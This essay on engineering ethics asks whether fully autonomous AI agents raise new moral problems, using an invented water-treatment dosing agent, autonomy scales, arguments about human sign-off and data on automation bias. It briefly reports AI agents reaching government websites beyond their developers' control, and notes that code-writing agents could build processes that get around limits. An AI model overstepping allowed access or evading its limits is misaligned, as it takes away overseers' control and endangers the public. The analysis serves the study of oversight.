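# Do fully autonomous AI systems raise distinctive engineering ethics concerns?

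## Human sign-off, full autonomy and what would count as distinctive

Engineering ethics deals with what engineers owe to the public, to their clients and to each other. It developed around works such as bridges and boilers, which require sign-off: an engineer with the authority to do so approves the design, and accepts responsibility for it, before anyone builds or uses it. Machines have long run by themselves after that approval. In the eighteenth century, the Watt governor corrected the speed of steam engines without anyone approving each correction. Unlike a governor, an AI system can choose its own course of action from a wide range of possibilities. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether this ability changes the morality of letting a machine act unsupervised or only makes an old decision harder.

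### The duties behind a signature

In the United States, a standard statement of these duties is the Code of Ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Its first canon requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They must also work only where they are competent, keep their public statements objective and truthful, and accept personal responsibility for their professional activities. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers also may not sign a plan outside their competence, or one that they did not direct and control (the idea behind the licensing rule of "responsible charge").

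The code does not mention AI. NSPE (2026) traces it to canons that the society's board approved in 1946, and the latest change it lists, from 2019, concerns treating people with dignity and without discrimination. Since 1954, a Board of Ethical Review has interpreted the code between revisions through hypothetical cases. In a separate position statement on AI, NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. The society lists water among the critical domains and wants upgrades held to the same standard of care as the first launch. The position statement is advocacy by a body of licensed engineers and does not bind unlicensed software developers.

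British engineers have a broader document, the *Statement of Ethical Principles*, which the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Engineering Council issue jointly. It covers all aspiring and practising engineering professionals, including students, apprentices, trades and managers. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Ethical principles for the engineering profession* dates the statement to 2005 and its latest revision to February 2026. The statement's principles overlap heavily with the American canons, though one concerns responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. The Engineering Council says that responsibility to society includes reporting unsafe practice inside or outside the workplace.

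The ordinary duties are fairly clear, but it is less clear what an engineer's sign-off covers when the work involves AI.

### An invented waterworks, and what people sign there

In an invented example, the water utility for a town of 80,000 people buys an AI agent built by a software company. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes steps towards a goal. This one reads sensors for flow, cloudiness, acidity and chlorine, and adjusts the doses of the chemicals that disinfect the water, clump dirt together and correct acidity. It makes 300 adjustments a day, or one every 4.8 minutes on average. The utility sets the agent's goal, which is to keep the water within legal limits at the lowest chemical cost. The company wrote a fixed set of functions that the agent can use, such as reading a sensor, setting a pump's rate or calling for help. On each shift, one of the utility's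 operators runs the plant from the control room and can take over the pumps by hand. The residents who drink the water had no say in the purchase and have no other supplier.

The utility's chief engineer has to decide whether the agent may run without a person approving each change. At this plant, "human sign-off" could mean several things that are easy to confuse.

One case is sign-off on a design that AI produced. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to draw up a new pipe layout for the dosing room. The tool finishes its work before construction starts, and the drawings don't change while the engineer checks them, so any errors are already there to be found.

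Signing off the dosing agent as a product before release is a different act. The software company approves the agent for sale and the chief engineer accepts it for use, but neither can look at the dosing changes they are approving, because the agent has not made them yet. They have to rely on tests, limits and an argument that the agent's future behaviour will be safe enough. On NSPE's view of upgrades, they would have to take the same care again with each new version.

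Then there is approval of each action. The agent proposes a change, and the pump's rate stays where it is until the operator accepts.

A plant can have the first two of these without the last, approval of each action, and that is normally what people mean when they talk about AI acting "without human sign-off". Somebody still signed off on the release, but much more depends on that decision when nobody approves each action. At 300 changes a day, one release signature covers about 110,000 dosing changes a year.

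### Degrees of autonomy

"Fully autonomous" is also an ambiguous term. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful five-level scale, adapted from earlier work. The scale ranks systems by how much the AI model's output, rather than what people wrote beforehand, determines what a program does. The right-hand column below applies it to the invented plant.

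| Level | What the model's output determines | What people still control | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The whole flow | The model summarises the day's sensor readings |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each function works | The model sorts an alarm as urgent or routine |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its settings | What functions the program performs | The program asks for a chlorine rate and the model supplies it |
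| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | The model watches the sensors and changes doses all day |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Nothing, on this scale | The model writes and runs a new dosing program |

Mitchell and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on the details of such levels. They use "fully autonomous" only for systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they argue that nobody should build them.

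The scale does not measure how much harm a system can do or record whether anyone approves its actions. An agent that writes and runs code to tidy a spreadsheet on an isolated computer reaches the top level, though it can do almost no harm. The dosing agent can make a town ill, but it only reaches the fourth level because it cannot write new functions. A utility could also require approval at any level, for example by holding the agent's new code until an engineer has read it. The chief engineer needs to know whether the system selects and carries out consequential actions without a person approving each one. The dosing agent would be fully autonomous in that sense, even though it only reaches the fourth level.

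The levels still matter for reviewing a release. If the agent can only call a fixed set of functions, a reviewer can go through the list and cap each one, so that no command can push the chlorine pump past a certain rate. Once the agent can write new code, there is no complete list. Limits outside the software, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, would work in both cases.

Autonomy can also vary in ways this scale ignores. Wheeler's *Autonomy* builds on an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who counts a system as more autonomous the more its past experience shapes its responses, the more its controlling mechanisms arise from within it instead of from an outside design, and the more it can examine and modify those mechanisms. Simple regulators, such as the steam governor and the one that Mitchell and colleagues mention, which kept the flow constant in a water clock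 from around 250 BCE, score at or near zero on all three measures. The role of experience matters in practice because engineers often test one unit and approve every identical copy. If the dosing agent kept learning after installation, copies at two waterworks might respond differently to the same water, and a test of one would be weaker evidence about the other.

### Systems that would choose their own ends

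All of this concerns an agent's freedom to choose how to reach a goal that the utility has set. Philosophers have usually meant something more by autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) draws on Kant's idea of giving oneself the law and applies "full autonomy" only to an agent that decides for itself its goal or principle of action. By that standard, a self-driving car is not fully autonomous, however well it drives, because someone else gave it the goal of taking people safely from one place to another.

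Many writers on the long-term risks of AI hold that no rational artificial agent could be autonomous in this sense. Their reasoning, which Totschnig calls the finality argument, is roughly that a rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with an AI that has the goal of making paper clips, becomes vastly more capable than people, and turns the universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering its goal.

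Totschnig replies that the argument wrongly treats an agent's goals as separate from its understanding of the world. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it believes, so the meaning of the goal can shift as the agent learns. He borrows a puzzle about the paper-clip case: if the AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, do the objects it makes still count as paper clips? He also argues that whether an agent regards a goal as valid depends on how it understands the world. He claims only that full autonomy of this kind is possible in general, not that anyone could build it at the time of writing.

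The point about meaning seems the stronger half, and it has some force even for systems that lack autonomy in Kant's sense. Suppose the utility tells the dosing agent to keep the water "safe". The wording could stay the same while the agent learns to treat "safe" as "the sensors read within limits", which is different when a sensor is faulty. The agent would not have adopted a new purpose, but the chief engineer would have signed off on one interpretation of the goal and released a system that acts on another. Engineers already know this as a problem of specification. A system that set its own ends would be much stranger to approve, because engineers take for granted that a person decided what the machine is for. Such a system is a serious candidate for a new moral problem, but it is not the kind the chief engineer has to decide about.

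### The older argument about computer ethics

Philosophers argued for decades about how to tell whether the moral problems raised by ordinary computers were new, and that debate already contains most of the available arguments.

In 1985, the philosopher James Moor suggested in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that computers give people new choices for which they have no policy, or only an inadequate one. He called these gaps policy vacuums. Filling them is hard because people are often confused about what they are dealing with, such as whether a computer program is more like a text or a machine. According to Moor, in a basic problem of computer ethics the technology is essential, and people are unsure what to do or even how to understand the situation. He excluded wrongs that involve computers only incidentally, such as a burglar's theft of office computers.

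Before modern AI, Moor also worried about calculations too large for anyone to inspect, and thought that people would have to decide when to trust them. His example of a decision with grave consequences was the launch of nuclear weapons, where there may be no time to confirm what a computer indicates.

Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, made the bolder claim that some ethical problems would not have arisen without computers. To test a problem, he looked for a satisfactory analogy, meaning a case with a machine other than a computer, from which our moral judgments carry over easily. If there is none, the problem is unique. One of his cases is a hospital computer system in Washington that failed on September 19, 1989. The system counted days from the start of 1900 and stored the total in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, so the whole system collapsed on day 32,768.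 Maner observes that a car's odometer also runs out of digits, but the brakes and engine keep working when it does. By 1996 he had given up his earlier view that problems which computers merely aggravate also deserve special status.

The hospital case shows what is wrong with the argument. Computers can fail in ways that odometers cannot, but it does not follow that the failure raises a new moral question. The obvious question about the hospital, whether the people responsible tested a system that patients depended on, is a long-standing one in engineering. According to WelTec course notes, the philosopher Herman Tavani makes the general objection that it is a fallacy to infer unique ethical issues from unique features of a technology. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, likewise found none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique, and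 would have been surprised to find one, since moral issues rarely stay within a single field. But they thought the issues novel enough that standard moral theories could not serve as the foundation of computer ethics.

Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, takes a position between these two, describing the problems as "new species of traditional moral issues". Ownership is an old issue, but software was not quite like anything people had owned before, and lawmakers had to decide what it was before they could apply the law. Johnson attributes the novelty to the means by which people act. Someone alone in a room can release a virus that harms thousands by pressing a few keys. The harm is of a familiar kind and requires no new ethical theory, but applying old rules mechanically to the new case may not work either.

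This seems the most reasonable of the three positions, but it does not much help the chief engineer, who already suspects that the dosing agent is a new kind of system. The engineer needs to know whether the difference is large enough to require a change in practice.

### Telling new problems from familiar ones

Whether a concern is new depends on what "new" means. In *Foundational issues in information ethics*, Himma (2007) distinguishes several claims that people make about uniqueness. One is that our basic moral categories, such as obligatory and permissible, do not fit some acts involving computers, which Himma sees little reason to believe. Another is that computers have moral properties that no other non-living artifact has. Two more plausible claims are that existing moral theories fail to cover some problem, and that they may cover it but we lack the analogies to see how they apply.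 A problem would be new in kind if either of these last two claims were true of it.

To find out, one can adapt Maner's method by replacing the AI with the nearest arrangement that engineers already know how to handle. Maner allowed only machines as comparisons, which is too narrow here because engineering ethics has long covered people who delegate work to other people. A trained junior technician who adjusts doses without asking is at least as good a comparison for the dosing agent as a steam governor is. Allowing human comparisons makes it harder for a problem to count as new in kind. This stricter test is appropriate because the dispute is over whether existing ethics is adequate for such problems.

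A problem is new in kind if moral judgments do not carry over from any such comparison. It is stronger in degree if the judgments carry over but the practices engineers rely on no longer work at the new speed, scale or complexity. It is familiar if the judgments carry over and the practices still work. The first two kinds of problem count as distinctive. This test is slightly broader than Maner's final view because it includes some problems that the technology only aggravates, provided someone can identify the practice that no longer works.

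If the software company hides bad test results from the utility, that is a familiar problem of dishonesty about a product. If the single operator on shift cannot follow a change every 4.8 minutes, the comparison with the junior technician still holds, because in both cases somebody has to supervise work they have delegated. Whether ordinary supervision can keep up is a question of fact, so this concern may be stronger in degree. If the agent poisons people and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It would be new in kind if no comparison with human delegation or ordinary machinery fits.

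It is possible to cheat on the question of distinctiveness by choosing how to describe a case, because every problem is familiar when described abstractly enough ("someone was careless and others suffered") and new when described in enough technical detail. Much of the disagreement between Johnson and Maner is about which level of description to use. The level that matters to engineers is the one at which they act, where they have a particular duty and a normal procedure for meeting it, such as supervising a delegate or testing a product before release.

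A familiar problem can still be serious and unsolved. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) uses a different test, under which something is a genuine problem for AI ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. Many old engineering dilemmas would meet that condition. Müller also suspects that people in ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate how far existing rules, such as product liability, already apply. If he is right, anyone who claims that a problem is new should bear the burden of proof.

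## Moral arguments for and against letting a system act alone

If the chief engineer at the waterworks decided to keep approval of each dosing change, the most obvious justification would be safety. Mitchell and colleagues offer a general argument of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. People cede all control to an agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints.
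3. Such an agent has no clear benefit to set against those risks.
4. Therefore, nobody should develop one.

Mitchell and colleagues base the first premise on written sources rather than experiments. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what harm they might cause from industry surveys, case studies of working systems and news articles. They identified 14 recurring values and judged how increasing autonomy affects each. They mark nine as risks that autonomy amplifies: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they think more autonomy could also bring more benefit. The table below paraphrases some of their entries for the two highest levels.

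| Value | Multi-step agent, such as the dosing agent | Fully autonomous agent, in their sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors build on each other and become harder to spot | Acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can verify or correct |
| Consistency | Takes different, unpredictable routes to the same goal | Behaves unpredictably, with no way to ensure consistency between runs |
| Assistance | Manages whole workflows, but may make significant decisions that need review | Automates complex processes completely, but could make major decisions without oversight |
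| Efficiency | Improves complex workflows, but takes a lot of time to debug | Automates as much as possible, but uses resources unpredictably |
| Equity | May correct bias, but biases also compound from step to step | Creates and amplifies biases that nobody can detect or correct |

These are judgments about what could happen, since nobody counted accidents at each level. Some entries in the last column also claim more than the definition of that level implies. An agent that runs new code might make errors that nobody can correct, but engineers can often read the code, record what it does and undo the results. The column also lists benefits, such as completely automating complex processes, that are hard to reconcile with the third premise.

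Their explanation of why risk should rise is more convincing. Actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. Chlorine disinfects less well in more alkaline water. The dosing agent could make the water slightly more alkaline to protect the pipes and cut the chlorine slightly to save money, leaving the town with poorly disinfected water while staying within the cap on each pump. An agent that writes code might also build a process that gets around a limit. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach and can block it from communicating with outsiders.

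Code-writing agents have since come into ordinary use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Mitchell and colleagues revised their paper in October 2025 but kept the same abstract, definitions, levels and method, so their argument must hold as originally stated.

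Whether the ban would cover ordinary coding tools depends on which of the paper's two wordings is used. The scale of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which would cover tools that programmers use every day. The claim that these tools have no clear benefit is no longer believable. The main text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that can run its code only on an isolated computer. On this narrower reading, the third premise is plausible, but the ban would apply to few products that anyone intends to sell.

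Constraints can fail, though. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got into the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing at first. The developers thought they controlled the agents. The argument therefore supports a condition on release better than a ban. Nobody should release a code-writing agent unless it cannot change its own limits and someone has tested that those limits hold. Engineers have long put guards around dangerous machinery, but the machinery could not write a program to get past the guard. The concern is therefore stronger for code-writing agents, but it is not new in kind.

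Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion about a different set of systems. On their three-level scale, a system achieves set objectives at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. They oppose only third-level systems that lack responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments, answer six counterarguments and list 15 pieces of evidence of misaligned values and other risks. They set no time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments would hold however far the technology advanced. The dosing agent is at their second level at most, so they could accept it even if a human didn't approve each action.

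### Acting for moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if somebody built a safe enough machine. As the philosopher John Danaher explains in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), their complaint is that campaigners say such weapons could not meet the laws of war, a shortcoming that better engineering might remove.

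One argument against letting a system act alone is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that this assumes pre-programmed rules and neglects machine learning. This reply seems right, but a system that learns from examples can still make moral mistakes.

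The other argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. There is a moral reason not to give decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes, such as the belief that something counts in favour of the act, which machines lack.
3. Therefore, there is always a moral reason not to give such decisions to machines.

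Support for the first premise comes from human cases. Suppose an army recruits a sociopath who obeys the laws of war perfectly but is unmoved by the value of anyone's life, or a racist who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. Many people would object to a policy of deploying such soldiers, even if the results were no worse.

Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh this reason, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They apply this to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. But it would also spare civilians, which is a moral improvement.

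The best reply is that the people who deploy a machine can supply the moral reasons. Someone who installs a smoke alarm out of concern for their family does not need the alarm to share that concern. This reply works if those people have already settled the moral questions, but it weakens as they leave more of them to the machine. The chief engineer can decide how much safety margin to give up for cheaper chemicals and build that decision into the dosing agent's limits. If the agent makes that tradeoff itself, nobody has weighed the residents' health against the cost for moral reasons.

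The argument is also hard to confine to weapons. Purves and colleagues hope it does not apply to driverless cars, because they attribute the cars' advantage to fewer practical mistakes rather than better moral judgment. A car that has to choose between two people in its path is harder for them to exempt.

The argument applies a judgment about human soldiers to machines, so the concern it raises is an old one by the test of comparison with human delegates, though it may look like the best candidate for a new kind of concern. Engineering practice has mostly ignored motives. For example, a supervisor checks whether a technician is competent without asking whether the technician cares about the public.

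### The claim to a human decision

A related objection starts from the person on the receiving end:

1. Someone whom a decision gravely affects is owed consideration as a person by whoever decides.
2. A machine cannot give that consideration.
3. Therefore, a human being should make the decision, even if a machine would decide more accurately.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have usually admitted, at least in restricted domains. He still thinks there is something ethically wrong with such targeting, because even enemies in war owe each other recognition as persons.

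Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They also consider whether the same objections apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. That might explain why using autonomous weapons in war is wrong, but it does not apply to civilian engineering, where nobody has agreed to be a target.

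The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that people could build robots to apply the law without bias, whereas human judges and officials bring their biases to their decisions. He is responding to the view that a human should decide at the last moment before a weapon takes effect, because that is the final chance to reconsider. On MacIntosh's view, equal treatment matters more to the affected person than having a human decide.

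Both sides have reasonable arguments, and European Union law already partly accommodates each. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under some of the exceptions, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A bank can therefore sometimes let software refuse loans, provided that rejected applicants can have a person review the decision.

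The objection has little force against the dosing agent. When the agent changes the chlorine rate, it does not single anyone out, and an operator who made the same change would not be thinking about particular residents either. The objection would matter if the utility let the agent decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills. Engineers have not usually had to distinguish between these cases, since most of their machines did not make decisions about individuals.

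### Surrendering decisions to AI

People may also worry about handing over too many decisions, even if each one goes well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes between immediate harms from agents, such as scams, and gradual ones, such as the loss of human skills and the disempowerment of society. The argument is that people have an interest in governing themselves, whether or not they make the best decisions, and should therefore keep some decisions that AI would make better.

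In November 2026, this became a public dispute among the leaders of AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to unnamed sources, it is common at Anthropic to think people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. As Mills describes the reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over such decisions becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should mostly replace human drivers once statistics show they are safer.

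Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei argued that even if centralised authority were more efficient, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

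Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him on this. Amodei named some limits he might accept, including limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems.

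Observers disagree about how much of Amodei's denial to believe. Mills points to a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and added that AI already makes some decisions, including in Mowshowitz's own coding sessions.

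Some people in the AI industry see a handover to AI as unavoidable but not desirable. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a large company says that he does not prefer rule by AI but sees no other option. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and says that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Expecting a handover does not give anyone a moral reason to help bring it about.

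Amodei's distinction is useful, but it does not clearly classify every case. Keeping chlorine within legal limits is a task. Deciding which district loses water pressure first during a drought is closer to governing, even though the agent would use the same pumps to carry it out. The chief engineer can reserve decisions of that kind for people. It is less clear what any one engineer can do about the cumulative effect of automation. A thousand utilities could each make a defensible decision to automate and together leave a country with hardly anyone who can run a waterworks. Engineers approve one system at a time, so existing practice may not be able to address this concern, even if each step is familiar.

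### Preventing harm, filling gaps and acting in time

The main argument on the other side is that keeping a person in charge can hurt people:

1. If there are two ways to do a necessary job, people ought to choose the one that harms fewest, other things being equal.
2. For some jobs, a system acting alone harms fewer people than a person would.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, people ought to let the system act alone in those jobs.

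The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the military version of the argument. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he holds that a robot soldier need not be morally perfect as long as it performs better than the average human soldier. He relied mainly on a survey by the US Army's medical command during the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and in some cases did not know what counted as one. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues more cautiously that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons and not to ban them yet, but does not conclude that anyone should use them.

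Strawser argued that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose them to potentially lethal risk if a less risky means would work as well. Purves and colleagues find the extension of this principle to autonomous weapons compelling, even though they object to the weapons.

The second premise is a factual claim that needs data comparing people and machines at the particular job. Even if it is true, the conclusion does not immediately follow, because there is often a third option in which the system proposes an action and a person approves it. If that arrangement harms fewer people than either the system or the person acting alone, the duty to minimise harm is a reason to require approval.

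The condition "other things being equal" also matters. Chlorine in the water supply can injure dialysis patients if a clinic fails to remove it. A system that made fewer residents ill overall but put these patients in more danger would not clearly be an improvement. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2016) treats the fair distribution of risk as the crucial question for military robots. Civil engineers have their own standards of acceptable risk.

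The comparison changes where no expert is available. Suppose a village waterworks has nobody on duty at night. If a storm muddies the river at 2 a.m. and the agent needs approval to change the doses, they will stay wrong until morning. An agent that is worse than a good operator might still be much better than nobody. But the strength of this argument depends on why nobody is there, since the utility could dismiss the night operator to save money and then cite the operator's absence as a reason for autonomy.

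Speed is a stronger reason, because hiring more people won't make them react faster. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal. If harm will arrive sooner than that, requiring approval amounts to forbidding the action. At the waterworks, a valve should close by itself when chlorine gas leaks into the dosing room. But this doesn't justify letting the agent make all its other changes alone, because water quality usually changes over minutes or hours.

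A system that responds quickly can also make mistakes quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The consequences of a mistake depend on whether it can be reversed. Closing a valve unnecessarily interrupts the chlorine supply for a while, but nobody can call back a nuclear missile.

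### Airbags, lifts and grid relays

Defenders of autonomy can point out that people already trust their lives to devices that act without human approval. An airbag inflates in well under a tenth of a second after a crash begins. A lift has a brake that grips the rails if the car falls too fast. On the electricity grid, protection relays detect a short circuit and signal a circuit breaker to open within a few hundredths of a second. Hardly anyone thinks the engineers who released these devices neglected a duty. If an AI agent does not differ from these devices in any morally relevant way, releasing it can be acceptable too.

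The usual reply is that engineers can list in advance everything these devices will do. An airbag either inflates or stays folded, and an engineer decided which sensor readings should make it inflate. In that sense a person made the decision, only earlier and in general terms. Nobody has made the dosing agent's decisions in this way, because it may receive combinations of readings that its developers never considered.

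This difference is real but smaller than it looks. Engineers can list what a device will do without knowing what will happen as a result. In the 1990s, American airbags killed dozens of children in minor crashes, although they inflated as their designers intended. On August 14, 2003, a relay in Ohio reacted to heavy loading as if it were a fault and disconnected a major power line. The failures that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

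An engineer can list and cap the functions of an AI agent that doses drinking water with chlorine, but no one can list when it will use each one. A low chlorine rate is fine for clean water but dangerous for contaminated water. A cap on the pump does not prevent underdosing, and a minimum rate high enough for the most contaminated water would spoil the taste of the rest.

The precedent therefore applies only in some cases. If every action open to the agent, alone or in combination, would be tolerable in every situation it could meet, the agent is morally much like a relay, however it chooses among those actions. Otherwise, releasing it is more like letting the junior technician work unsupervised. Utilities can't list in advance everything a technician might do either, but they delegate to technicians after training them and watching them work. Engineers have much less experience in judging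 when an AI agent has earned the same trust.

### What a better safety record would settle

Suppose the dosing agent turned out to be safer than the operator, counting every kind of harm and every group of residents. Mitchell and colleagues' argument would then be much weaker, because it rests on risk. The reply to the airbag precedent would also be weaker, since the main reason to want a list of behaviours is to rule out dangerous ones.

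The moral-reasons objection would still apply in principle, but Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough gain in safety could outweigh it. For water treatment, where nobody is choosing whom to harm, the gain would not need to be very large. The claim to a human decision would still apply wherever a system decides a particular person's fate, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the system is.

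The worry about self-government would also remain, and one part of it would get worse. The safer the agent became, the less often the operator would have to take over the pumps, and the less able the operator would be to do so when the agent failed. The residents could still complain that nobody had asked them about the agent. They could have made the same complaint about the operator, but they could at least have found out who the operator was and gone to argue with that person.

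## Checking whether human approval reduces harm

Requiring a person to approve each dosing change makes the town safer only if that person stops enough of the bad changes. Before installing a gas detector in the dosing room, an engineer would ask how many leaks it detects, how often it gives false alarms and how much it costs to run. The same questions apply to an operator who approves an AI agent's proposals, but people seldom ask them, perhaps because having a person at the controls already seems like a precaution.

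### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose that a share p of the agent's proposed actions are harmful and that the reviewer catches a share c of those. The reviewer also wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones. Call the harm of a bad action H and the loss from a wrong refusal K, in the same units. On average, each review then prevents pcH of harm and causes (1 − p)fK of loss. Before staff costs, review pays when

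pcH > (1 − p)fK

At the hypothetical waterworks, the agent proposes 300 changes a day. The table shows the results if the operator catches half of the bad proposals (c = 0.5) and rejects one in fifty good proposals (f = 0.02).

| Harmful share of proposals (p) | Harmful proposals a day | Caught a day | Wrong refusals a day | Review pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1.5 | About 6 | About 4K |
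| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | About 6 | About 40K |

The operator refuses about six good changes a day in both cases, since nearly all the proposals are good. When only one proposal in a thousand is harmful, the operator refuses about 40 good changes for every harmful one caught. Review by the same operator therefore becomes harder to justify as the agent proposes fewer harmful changes.

Whether H is larger than 40K depends on the day. On an ordinary day, a wrong refusal might waste a few dollars' worth of chemicals before the agent proposes again, and poorly disinfected water would be far more than 40 times as bad. During a storm that muddies the river, refusing a necessary increase could leave the water poorly disinfected. K would then be about as large as H, so a reviewer with these error rates would do more harm than good.

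Staff time can easily cost more than the wrong refusals. If each approval takes four minutes, 300 a day take 20 hours. An operator who gets a new proposal every 4.8 minutes has 48 seconds between reviews to run the rest of the plant. At $45 an hour, each review costs $3. Catching one harmful change then costs $600 if one proposal in a hundred is harmful, and $6,000 if one in a thousand is. The utility would pay $6,000 to prevent an outbreak of illness, but not to stop a slightly wasteful dose that the agent would have corrected five minutes later.

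The formula treats p and c as fixed, but they probably vary in practice. Engineers may test an agent less thoroughly if they know someone will check each action, which raises p. The catch rate may also fall as bad proposals become rare. In visual search experiments, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Similarly, an operator who has approved a thousand good changes in a row has little reason to expect a bad one next.

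### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers knew about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, long before AI agents existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias in terms of how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Requiring approval for each action can help only with errors of commission. If the dosing agent fails to propose more chlorine when the water needs it, the operator receives no request to review.

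Some of the worst results come from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside a rating suggested by an AI, which they had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. If a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, even the very experienced radiologists had a catch rate slightly below the 0.5 in the table. The radiologists also saw wrong suggestions far more often than the operator would.

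Other experiments are more encouraging about c but less encouraging about f. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how 1,592 members of the public and a group of US Military Academy cadets responded to advice from an AI system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A reviewer who trusts a good machine too little can cancel out the benefit of the errors they catch, though discussions of human oversight tend to focus on people who trust machines too much.

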